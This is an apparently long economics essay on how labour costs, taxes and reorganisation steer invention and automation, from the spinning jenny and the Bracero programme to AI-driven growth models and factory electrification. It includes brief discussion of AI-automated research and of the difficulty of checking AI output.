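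By one report, Britain had 20,070 spinning jennies in 1788. France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all of them in state-supported factories. Ignorance of the machine can't explain the French figure, because John Holker, the French government's inspector of foreign manufactures, sent his son to Lancashire to get a jenny in 1771, and officials then promoted copies of it.

Allen concluded from this that developing the jenny, which he estimated cost no more than £500, was worthwhile only where people would use it. High wages weren't enough by themselves. The Dutch Republic had them too, but it had no cotton industry and so no market for a cotton-spinning machine. The argument about invention is weaker than the argument about use, however. Hargreaves never managed to enforce his patent, so he collected little of the profit that was supposed to justify the expense. And although French spinners weren't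 interested in a machine designed in Lancashire, a French inventor might have designed a different one to suit French prices.

Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, objected that a poor spinner with a faster machine would probably spin more yarn rather than take more time off. In Allen's central case she would then gain 200 days' worth of extra output a year instead of saving 67 days, and the French return would exceed 50% if merchants kept paying the same price per pound of yarn. Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, accepted that spinning more yarn was the more realistic assumption. He reported that the jenny was still profitable in England but not in France once he included the work of preparing the extra cotton and winding the yarn, which the jenny did not speed up.

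### The dispute over spinners' wages

Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, questioned whether English spinners earned high wages. Allen's figures came largely from pamphleteers and travellers, some of whom were arguing for a position on the cloth trade. Humphries and Schneider instead used the accounts of merchants, workhouses and spinning schools. Historians had assumed that a woman could spin about a pound of fibre a day, but in these records only the best spinners managed four pounds a week.

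Allen replied that pupils and paupers were slower than ordinary spinners, and that many of the others must have worked only part of the day. He had put full-time earnings at 8 pence a day for much of the century and assumed that a typical spinner worked 40% of full time. That gives 3.2 pence a day, close to Humphries and Schneider's averages after 1730. He also noted that low wages would have made the jenny less attractive, because it saved only women's labour.

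In their answer, *Losing the Thread*, Humphries and Schneider expanded their data to 4,283 wage observations and argued that many spinners worked full days whenever they could get fibre. A merchant who paid by the pound paid the same however long the spinning took, so if the cost of spinning drove people to invent machines, the payment per pound, or *piece rate*, should have risen beforehand. Humphries and Schneider found no statistically significant trend in it. In 2015 Allen had written that spinners' earnings peaked at 12 pence a day in the early 1770s, close to the date of the new machines, but he left that figure out of his reply.

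The dispute over hours matters less for the jenny's return in England than its intensity suggests. Allen's formula depends on how much a woman earned from spinning over the whole year, whether in many short days or fewer long ones. With his other assumptions unchanged, she needed to earn about 377 pence a year for a jenny to return 15%. At 3.2 pence for a full day, that would take 118 days of spinning, which a woman who spun for much of the year could easily have exceeded. Humphries and Schneider's data also contain no French wages, so they can't refute a comparison between the two countries. They are a much stronger challenge to Allen's claim about timing. If spinning a pound of yarn wasn't becoming more expensive before 1764, wages don't explain why Hargreaves built his machine then and not fifty years earlier.

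### After the braceros left

The end of the Bracero programme is a cleaner test because a government removed the workers on a known date. The programme had brought Mexican men to American farms on seasonal contracts since 1942. The United States ended it in December 1964, partly to raise the wages of American farm workers. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) measured how heavily each state had depended on the almost half a million excluded workers, and tracked wages and employment before and after the programme ended.

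If growers had kept the same crops and methods, wages should have risen most in the states that lost the most workers. The data rule out the predicted rise and are compatible with no effect on wages or employment. Clemens and colleagues attribute this largely to growers adopting labour-saving methods and changing what they planted. In California, for example, canning-tomato growers quickly adopted a mechanical harvester. Growers of crops that no machine could pick had to find other workers or plant less.

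But engineers and plant breeders at the University of California had been working on the tomato harvester since the 1940s, so the rush to buy it is evidence about adoption, which would have been much slower if nobody had already done the research. To measure the effect on invention itself, Shmuel San (2023), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, searched the text of patents for the names of crops. After 1964, patenting rose sharply for the crops that had relied most on braceros, and the effect was stronger for more labour-intensive tasks. San's evidence from farm values suggests that the policy left farm owners worse off despite the new machines.

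The episode also shows why a policy that makes labour scarce may not help the workers who remain. Once a machine is available, growers won't pay people more than it would cost to have the machine do the same job.

### Fuel prices and car patents

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, studied the direction of invention across the car industry. They sorted patents into "clean" ones, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars, and "dirty" ones, for internal combustion engines. Fuel prices in any one country change for every carmaker at once, along with much else, which makes their effect hard to isolate. So they calculated a separate fuel price for each firm, using a weighted average of national prices, including tax, with more weight on countries where the firm had sought more patents in earlier years. A carmaker that depended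 on Italian buyers therefore faced a different price from one that depended on American buyers.

Across 3,412 firms and individual inventors between 1986 and 2005, a 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones. Inventors also tended to keep patenting the kind of technology they had patented before, whether combustion engines or clean alternatives. Firms also followed the specialities of other inventors in the places where they did their research. These patterns are examples of *path dependence*, in which the outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions.

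Path dependence slows the shift to clean invention. In simulations by Aghion and colleagues, fuel prices had to be 40% above the 2005 level for the stock of clean knowledge to overtake the dirty stock within 15 years. The link between fuel prices and clean patents is only an association, since countries that tax fuel heavily may favour clean cars in other ways. They allowed for research subsidies and emission standards, but it's hard to measure every such policy. A patent also may not lead to a car that people buy.

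Acemoglu shows how one technology's head start over another can become permanent. If research on each technology makes only that technology easier to improve, and buyers regard the two as close substitutes, all research tends to go to whichever starts far enough ahead. He concludes that governments should subsidise clean energy research as well as tax carbon, and should start at once, because fossil-fuel technology pulls further ahead with each year of delay. If progress on one technology also helps the other, a lead matters much less.

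### Whether AI replaces workers or assists them

AI can be developed to do a person's job or to make the person better at it. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have modelled this as a race between automating existing tasks and creating new ones for people. In their model, automation can limit itself, because it lowers the demand for labour, and cheaper labour makes further automation less profitable. But Acemoglu notes that this isn't guaranteed, and that the model also allows a future in which capital does all or nearly all the work.

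Taxes may encourage firms to automate. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that American taxes took between 25.5% and 33.5% of the return to labour in the 2010s. For equipment and software the figure was about 10%, falling to about 5% after the tax reform of 2017. A firm can therefore gain by automating a task even if the machine is slightly worse than the worker, because it saves on tax. They calculated that the best mix of taxes on labour and capital would raise employment by about 4%.

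The 5% figure relied on a temporary rule that let firms deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they bought it. Congress had scheduled the deduction to shrink from 2023, and it was down to 40% at the start of 2025. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which became law in July 2025, permanently restored the full deduction for equipment acquired after 19 January 2025. It also let firms deduct the cost of research done in the United States immediately, instead of spreading it over five years.

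With a corporate tax rate of 21%, a company that immediately deducts the cost of a $100,000 server saves $21,000 in tax and later pays 21% of what the server earns. The government bears the same share of the cost as it takes of the return, so the corporate tax no longer discourages the purchase. Firms also deduct wages immediately, but labour is still taxed more heavily than machines because wages carry payroll tax and personal income tax as well.

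A firm that rents AI by the token gets no direct benefit from the 2025 law, because it could already deduct such bills as an ordinary expense. It gains only if the companies that own the data centres charge less for computing. Payroll tax affects it more directly. In the earlier worked example, an AI agent saved money if an hour of a person's work cost more than about $42. An employee earning $40 an hour costs just over $43 once the employer's 7.65% payroll tax is added, which makes the agent cheaper. The effect may shrink over time, since economists generally expect employers to pass much of the tax on through lower wages. It is also small compared with price differences between models, which can move the threshold by tens of dollars.

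Acemoglu and Restrepo also argued in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020) that a few large technology companies pay for much of the research, and that their business models and outlook favour removing people from a process. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson similarly argued that engineers, executives and policymakers have too much incentive to imitate human workers and too little to extend what those workers can do. One plausible commercial reason is that a supplier can price a replacement against a salary the customer already pays, whereas the value of better work by the same employee is harder to prove.

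Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb replied in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that automating one person's skill often assists someone else. London taxi drivers spent years memorising the city's streets. Satellite navigation made that knowledge much less valuable and let many people who lacked it drive for a living. The jenny similarly multiplied the output of the woman who used it, while other spinners lost their work. An inventor may have little control over which effect dominates, because that depends on how much more of the product people want once it gets cheaper.

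The reply is stronger for general-purpose models than it was for earlier software. Better engines did little to improve batteries, but a model that gets better at reading contracts becomes more useful both to a lawyer and to a firm that wants fewer lawyers. Because progress in one direction carries over to the other, by Acemoglu's own reasoning an early lead for AI that replaces workers is less likely to shut out AI that assists them. Developers still decide which products to build on a model and whether to train it mainly to finish tasks alone. Taxes and business models can influence those decisions, even if they have less effect on the underlying research.

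The evidence on how people use AI is mixed. Anthropic classifies samples of conversations with its Claude models by whether the user hands over a task or works through it with the model. Its *Economic Index* report of September 2025 found that the share of conversations in which users delegated a whole task with little discussion had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Businesses that built Claude into their own software used it to automate in 77% of cases. But by November 2025, collaboration was again more common than automation in the consumer app, at 52% of conversations compared with 45%. These figures cover only one supplier, and handing over a task doesn't necessarily replace anyone, because the task might otherwise have gone undone.

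Whether people use AI to automate work or to assist with it does seem to matter for jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the largest American payroll company. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed occupations, even after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate, and did not appear where they mostly use it for assistance. The study can't separate the effect of taxes from the effect of what the models happen to do well. To do for AI what Aghion and colleagues did for cars, someone would need to compare developers whose customers face different taxes on labour.

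## How tasks that resist automation limit growth

If architectural drawings became free, builders would save the architects' fees, but the country would get only a few more houses because builders would still need bricklayers, electricians and planning permission. A *weak link* is an essential task whose low output limits total output, however well people or machines do the other tasks. Economists who expect AI to raise growth only gradually rely heavily on this idea. Weak links would hold back the economy even if every firm automated each task as soon as doing so was profitable, so their argument doesn't depend on firms being slow to adopt AI.

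### What a free task is worth

Suppose an economy's output *Y* comes from two tasks, and people or machines do an amount *Y*<sub>1</sub> of one and *Y*<sub>2</sub> of the other. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which the previous section applied to kinds of workers, here measures how far extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of the other. When *σ* is 0.5,

1/*Y* = *a*<sub>1</sub>/*Y*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>/*Y*<sub>2</sub>,

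where *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> are constants for the importance of each task. If both constants are 0.5 and there is one unit of each task, output is 1. Doubling task 1 raises output to 1.33. Even an unlimited amount of task 1 raises it only to 2, because task 2 is still scarce.

In a competitive market, the share of total cost that goes to task 1 is *s* = *a*<sub>1</sub>*Y*/*Y*<sub>1</sub>, and the share that goes to task 2 is 1 − *s* = *a*<sub>2</sub>*Y*/*Y*<sub>2</sub>. If task 1 becomes free and unlimited, its term drops out of the first equation. The new output *Y*′ then satisfies 1/*Y*′ = *a*<sub>2</sub>/*Y*<sub>2</sub> = (1 − *s*)/*Y*, so

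*Y*′ = *Y*/(1 − *s*).

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put software at about 2% of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, *σ*, is 1/2, free and unlimited software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. For any *σ* below 1, the multiplier is 1/(1 − *s*) raised to the power *σ*/(1 − *σ*), where *s* is software's share of GDP. When *σ* reaches 1, the other tasks no longer limit output, and making a single task free and unlimited would make output infinite.

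This calculation leaves the amount of other work unchanged, but the people and equipment that used to produce the software could move to other tasks. Those tasks used a share 1 − *s* of all inputs and could now use all of them. If everyone who moved were as productive in the new work as the people already doing it, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1 − *s*).

| Share of costs that becomes free | *σ* | Gain if other work stays the same | Gain if freed workers and equipment move |
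|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| 2% | 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| 2% | 0.75 | 6.2% | 8.4% |
| One third | 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| One third | 0.5 | 50% | 125% |
| One third | 0.75 | 238% | 406% |

The one-third rows are based on a case in which Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI does all the work a person could do remotely at a computer. They report only the smaller gain, which at their preferred *σ* of 0.3 is 19%, or about nine years of ordinary growth. The larger gain, 78%, is an upper limit because displaced workers may be less productive in their new jobs, as an accountant retrained as an electrician might be. Much of the benefit of automating office work would therefore depend on whether the people it displaced found other useful work.

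### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti's full model has a continuous range of tasks, each done by labour or capital, whichever is cheaper. A single firm faces the same condition when it decides whether to adopt a machine. At the moment a firm switches a task to a machine, the two methods cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving while people's unaided skills hardly change. For example, a graduate without a computer probably can't invert a matrix much faster today than in 1950.

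To measure these gains, Jones and Tonetti used official figures for the American private business sector from 1950 to 2023, for farming from 1950 to 2021, and for four industries from 1987 to 2017. The figures cover output, workers, capital and the income each receives, but not which tasks machines perform. Jones and Tonetti therefore had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list tasks that an industry needed throughout the period and estimate how much of each task machines did at ten-year intervals. By its estimates, machines did a third of private business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

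They also had to assume that the tasks firms automate at any time use, on average, at least as much labour as the other tasks people still do. They justify this with *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which raises their measured productivity, and the assumption sets a minimum for that effect.

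With *σ* at 0.3, the minimum is 1.7%/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4% a year. Measured labour productivity grew by 2.3%, so the combined contribution of people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of improvement would have been slightly negative at best. Overall productivity, meaning output beyond what extra workers and capital explain, still grew by 1.2% a year. Since capital receives only 35% of income, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people to produce that growth.

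Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines improved just as fast as they did. Private business would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth. As machines improve at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks become so cheap that further improvement adds little to growth. Farming would have lost only 28%, partly because capital makes up a much larger share of its costs.

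The 87% figure depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation were half what ChatGPT reported, the machines' advantage would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in that case. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. In the instructions they published for the car industry, they still ask for the share of farms that have automated each task, so the measurement is at an early stage. The result also changes with *σ*, from 57% when *σ* is 0.1 to 134% when it is 0.5, and a figure above 100% would mean that productivity had fallen.

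The estimates have changed between drafts. The February abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) put the machines' advantage at five points or more. A summary of a talk that month, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributed around half of past growth to automation, although it may have used a different measure. The thought experiment also assumes that engineers would have improved machines just as fast with far fewer uses for them, which is probably false given the market-size effect. The broader finding that growth required machines to spread to new tasks is more secure than any of the percentages.

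### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. Part of each year's output funds research, which produces new ideas. These ideas improve machines much more than people, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. This raises output, which funds more research.

If machines keep improving at the rate of the whole private business sector, growth per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than at constant growth. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Real incomes can't be infinite, so the model breaks down at that date, after a period of extremely fast growth. In newer simulations that Charles Jones (2026) presented in a May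 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth in the fast case reaches 13% by 2040, while the slow case barely changes.

The two futures differ in the strength of the feedback from ideas to output and back to ideas. Jones and Tonetti approximate it as

*Φ* ≈ [*l* + *x*/(1 − *σ*)]/*g*,

where *l* is the yearly improvement in people's own productivity (they assume 0.5%), *x* the automation rate and *g* the economy's initial growth rate of 3%, including population growth. An automation rate of 1.7% gives a *Φ* of about 1, and the computer industry's 4% gives about 2. Above 1, growth eventually explodes. Below 1, it settles at a steady rate.

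The slow case is very close to the dividing line, with an exact *Φ* of 0.95. That implies steady growth of 19% a year, nearly the tenfold acceleration that forecasters use to define transformative AI, although the economy takes a very long time to reach that rate. With *σ* at 0.5 instead of 0.3, the same approximation gives a *Φ* of 1.3, so whether growth ever explodes depends on a modest difference in assumptions about substitution. Whether a few tasks will always need people matters much less in the near term, and in the slow case it makes no visible difference to growth for 75 years.

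### Whether weak links last

Much of the forecast therefore rests on a low *σ*. Jones and Tonetti took 0.3 from a review of research on how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that all of these estimates are upper limits for *σ*, because they partly reflect firms automating more tasks. They also point out that computers' share of income in private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, while computing power increased enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown. Models of AI-driven growth typically use higher values, from 0.5 to 0.67, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

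Over decades, though, people can stop needing a task. An online newspaper, for example, needs no delivery round. The instructions to ChatGPT limited the list to tasks that an industry performed in 1950 and still performs, which excluded any that had since disappeared. The model can represent a new way of tilling soil, but not a food that makes tilling unnecessary. The permanence of tasks in the simulations therefore comes partly from how the tasks were chosen and modeled.

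A high price should also attract people who want to remove the bottleneck. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas improves machines on all tasks in fixed proportions, however valuable a particular improvement would be. Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that strong incentives would direct research at the bottlenecks. Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change supports this objection, since inventors in it turn towards whatever is scarce when *σ* is below 1. Jones himself lists high returns as a property of weak links. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model machines that improve as they collect data, and find that automation keeps spreading to new tasks when the tasks are hard to substitute.

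Scientists' use of AI offers some evidence against a quick correction. For Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), economists classified about 207,000 research sessions. Scientists used AI most where it already performed well, not on the problems they called hardest, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). But these scientists were choosing among existing tools, while Coey's objection concerns what developers will build next.

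Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomised trial that comes closer to showing a weak link. In the trial, 400 social scientists could use the coding agent Claude Code free for two months. Six months on, the number of empirical projects they had begun was 14% higher than in a control group, but they had submitted and posted no more papers. A later stage of the projects may have held them up. But six months is a short time in which to finish a paper, and the free access changed habits only moderately: 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group.

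The elasticity would matter far less if weak links stopped requiring human labour. Coey suggests adding "digital workers" to the model, a supply of labour that grows with investment instead of with population. General-purpose robots would do the same for physical work. If they could match a typical worker by about 2030, the remaining bottlenecks would be inputs such as energy and materials, which robots could also help to produce. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show such a change. But progress in software does not guarantee cheap and durable robot hands, and anyone who forecasts such robots by 2030 is assuming a solution to the physical tasks most likely to cause the delay.

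### When AI does the research

Past automation may be a poor guide to a technology that helps to improve itself. Coey notes that the model treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so it cannot represent how AI research in particular speeds up further AI research. He adds that AI may change research productivity by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, while the model's estimates of that productivity are based on past data.

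*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that feed into one another. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this as long as automation spreads fast enough. In both this model and Jones and Tonetti's, weak links slow growth until machines take them over, and the forecasts differ largely because of how soon that happens.

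In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The weak-link formula suggests that if the work Claude led had been 26% of the cost of research and had become free, output would rise by 35% with *σ* at 0.5, or by 83% if researchers moved to the remaining work. These figures are compatible with Anthropic's own judgement, reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The comparison is loose, because AI work is not free and the share of work that Claude leads is not a share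 of cost.

By the same formula, making 90% of the work free would multiply output by ten even if nobody moved, so a modest speed-up at 26% is not evidence that the speed-up will stay modest. Computing power could become the bottleneck instead, since AI researchers need it to run experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that estimates of *σ* between research labour and computing range from zero, where extra researchers cannot replace computing at all, to values where they can easily replace it.

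Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. METR's evaluators had extensive access to Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the company redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, and also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

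People often suggest that deciding what to investigate is the task that will keep humans in charge of research. In a paper with the same title as his talk, Jones writes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test. The human advantage in making such decisions may be shrinking. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test that compared Claude's choice of the next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

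### Checking as a weak link

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the lasting bottleneck is people's limited capacity to check what AI produces. In its account, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, while the cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on human time and experience. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens, and a growing share of output may look right without anyone knowing whether it is. Profits then move to whatever stays scarce, such as reliable data to check against and insurance for the results.

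In the earlier worked example, an AI agent took over a 90-minute job, but a person still spent 15 minutes reviewing its work and, on average, 18 minutes redoing failures. Even if the agent were free and instantaneous, one person could complete at most 2.7 times as many jobs as before. A perfectly reliable agent would raise this limit to six times, and any further increase would require spending less time on review.

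Scientists already do a lot of checking. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from scientists who use ChatGPT. On average, they asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed more expertise. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need for ways to verify AI's output.

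Machines can do some of the checking. Automated tests catch many faults in software, and a computer can verify a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Checking a business plan is much harder to automate because its quality may not become clear for years.

People can also skip checking, unlike bricklaying, because unchecked software still runs, whereas a house without walls is useless. The weak-link formula, in which output falls to zero without an essential task, therefore exaggerates how much verification limits output. Suppose a review costs $20 and catches a serious error once in fifty jobs. The review pays only if such an error would cost the firm more than $1,000. If the error would cost the firm $500 and its customers $5,000, the firm saves money by skipping the review, even though the firm and its customers are worse off overall. The customers' loss is an externality, so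 the firm will check too little unless the law, an insurer or the customers make it pay for that loss.

Competition could thus remove this bottleneck even if no one has solved the problem of verification. Output would grow faster for a time, and so would the number of hidden errors. Jones warns more generally that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its dangers sooner, because someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link.

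### When a weak link is an incentive

A weak link is a technical limit when no machine can do the task, because no wage is high enough to make automation profitable. If a machine can do the task, but only badly or at great expense, the limit comes from incentives and lasts only until wages rise enough to make automation worthwhile. The boundary between the two cases moves over time because high wages also encourage research into machines that can do the task.

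Jones and Tonetti list several tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for decades, for different reasons. Rewiring a renovated building is hard to automate today mainly for technical reasons, since a builder cannot buy a robot that does it at any realistic price. A better machine would not replace professional athletes, because spectators pay to watch people. Both technology and people's preferences limit the automation of running a kindergarten classroom or negotiating a delicate deal. Even if AI had the skill, parents and business partners might insist on a person they could hold responsible.

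Radiology shows how hard it can be to tell technical limits from incentives. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones observes that there are now more radiologists, on higher pay, and attributes this to the many things they do besides reading scans. But the model predicts higher pay for people who do the remaining weak links whether software cannot do that work or regulators and hospitals will not let it. A change in the rules would help to distinguish these explanations. If a country allowed software to report normal scans without a doctor and hospitals quickly adopted it, that would show that incentives had been limiting the automation of that task.

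## Why firms must reorganise before a technology pays

A hospital that let software report normal scans would still have to decide who answers for a missed tumour, how the other scans reach a doctor and what radiologists do with the time they save. *Complementary investment* is spending on reorganisation, training, data or processes without which a new technology yields little. A machine can therefore be cheaper than a person at one task and still not pay, because the firm has to make this investment too.

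### From one shaft to a motor on every machine

The best-known example is the electrification of American factories. In the early 1880s a typical factory had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned steel shafts hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how all the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and how one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

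At first, factories that bought large electric motors used them only to turn their old shafts. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing belts. Other owners divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and short shaft. The final arrangement, *unit drive*, put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts.

Unit drive used less energy, but energy was only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so even a large saving mattered little. The gain came from rearranging the factory. Owners could place machines in the order of the work, run cranes where the belts had been and add a wing without rehanging any shafts. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that electric driving often raised output by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Crocker had an interest in promoting motors because he had helped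 to found a company that made them, but managers who had bought motors gave similar accounts.

By Devine's figures, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. These shares include motors that turned the old shafts. Unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, spread later and became the most common arrangement only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first factory used an electric motor.

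The economic historian Paul David made this history famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were puzzled that computers had raised productivity so little. Electricity's effects would have seemed just as disappointing in 1900. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting then, two decades after Thomas Edison patented his light bulb.

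### Why owners kept their old factories

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, argue that the pace was slow before the 1920s largely because it didn't pay to replace a plant that still worked. The owner had already spent the money on the old building and its shafts and could not get it back by closing them. The following invented costs per unit of output show how this affects the decision.

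| Cost per unit | Existing steam plant | New steam plant | New electric plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $60 | $60 | $45 |
| Other running costs | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Buildings and machines | Already spent | $20 | $20 |
| Total | $90 | $110 | $95 |

A firm that needs a new factory builds an electric one, because its total cost is $95, compared with $110 for steam. An owner with a working steam plant keeps it, because running it costs only $90. He switches when the plant wears out and he would have to spend another $20 to replace it. Rivals with new electric factories don't force him to switch sooner, because they would lose money if they sold for less than $95.

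Higher wages can make the owner of a steam plant switch to electricity while the old plant is still in good order. If wages rise by half, running the old plant costs $120 per unit, while a new electric plant costs $117.50. This may have happened after the First World War. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wage in industry was 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Electricity from the regional utilities had also become much cheaper.

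Manufacturing productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. David and Wright credit both electrification and the new high-wage labour market. Because these changes happened at the same time, national figures cannot separate their effects, but output per unit of capital rose more in the industries where electric motors spread further.

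Toolmakers also caused some of the delay. In 1901 they still designed most machines for belts and pulleys, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive. Electric utilities removed some of the other obstacles. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free. Even so, Devine notes, utilities found it easier to sell such services to firms building new plants than to firms that already generated their own power.

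### The productivity J-curve

Accountants and government statisticians usually record a new machine as an investment but the work of reorganising around it as an everyday expense, even if that work creates something that lasts. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) worked out how this distorts measured productivity. While firms are reorganising, statisticians count the hours spent on it but not the value created, so productivity looks too low. Later, they count the extra goods but not the hidden asset that helps to produce them, so productivity growth looks too high. A chart of the error over time dips and then rises, like a letter J.

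Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce $10 million of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing goods and redesign the firm's processes around a new technology. The ten then return to production, and the firm uses the new processes for ten years until they become obsolete.

| Yearly output | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Years 3 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded goods, if the redesign works | $10m | $9m | $11m |
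| Goods plus the value of the redesign, if it works | $10m | $10m | $11m |
| Recorded goods, if the redesign disappoints | $10m | $9m | $10.2m |

When the redesign works, recorded productivity falls by 10% for two years and then settles 10% above where it began. The recorded fall is misleading because workers are as productive as before, but a tenth of what they produce is new processes, which aren't counted as output. The later figure overstates the gain because part of it only repays the firm for creating those processes. At 10% interest, recovering the two years' investment takes about $340,000 a year for ten years, which leaves a true gain of about 6.6%.

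The disappointing redesign also eventually raises recorded productivity by 2%, but the firm still loses money because the extra $200,000 a year doesn't cover the $340,000. A rise in productivity after a dip doesn't by itself show that an investment paid off.

During the first two years, output alone could not distinguish the successful firm from the disappointed one, but other evidence would help. If a J-curve explains weak returns to a technology, firms that adopted it early should be ahead of similar firms that adopted it recently, and the gains should be largest where firms changed how they work. Firms should also have records of the investment, such as staff time spent on training and redesign. A firm that buys subscriptions and changes nothing else is not building anything that could raise its returns later. If the early adopters drop the technology, or see no gains after the time a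 reorganisation normally takes, the likelier explanation is that it doesn't pay. Forecasters who predict a J-curve need to say roughly when the gains should appear, because otherwise they can explain away any result.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate the hidden assets that accompanied earlier waves of computing. If investors value a firm at far more than its computers and software cost, the difference may reflect the processes and skills the firm built around them. With these assets included, the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure. An earlier version of the paper put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004 and found that the effect of AI was still small but growing. If investors overrate a technology, the method will overstate the hidden assets, which is a serious worry when AI shares are expensive.

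### How AT&T replaced its operators

The American telephone company AT&T had money, skilled managers and its own equipment factory, but it did not automate its last local telephone exchange until 1978. Almon Strowger had invented a machine for connecting calls in 1889, and AT&T had installed its first dial telephones in 1919. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used company archives, newspapers and census records to find out why automation took so long.

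Automatic switching took roughly three decades, until the late 1910s, to match human operators for speed and accuracy. AT&T's early trials brought neither savings nor better service. The company had also built almost everything else around its operators, who timed calls, wrote the tickets it used for billing, helped callers who didn't know a number and handled emergencies. Customers asked for an exchange by name, which they could not enter on a numeric dial until AT&T printed letters beside the numbers. The company also had to replace handsets, print new directories, teach the public to dial and win regulators' approval for new prices.

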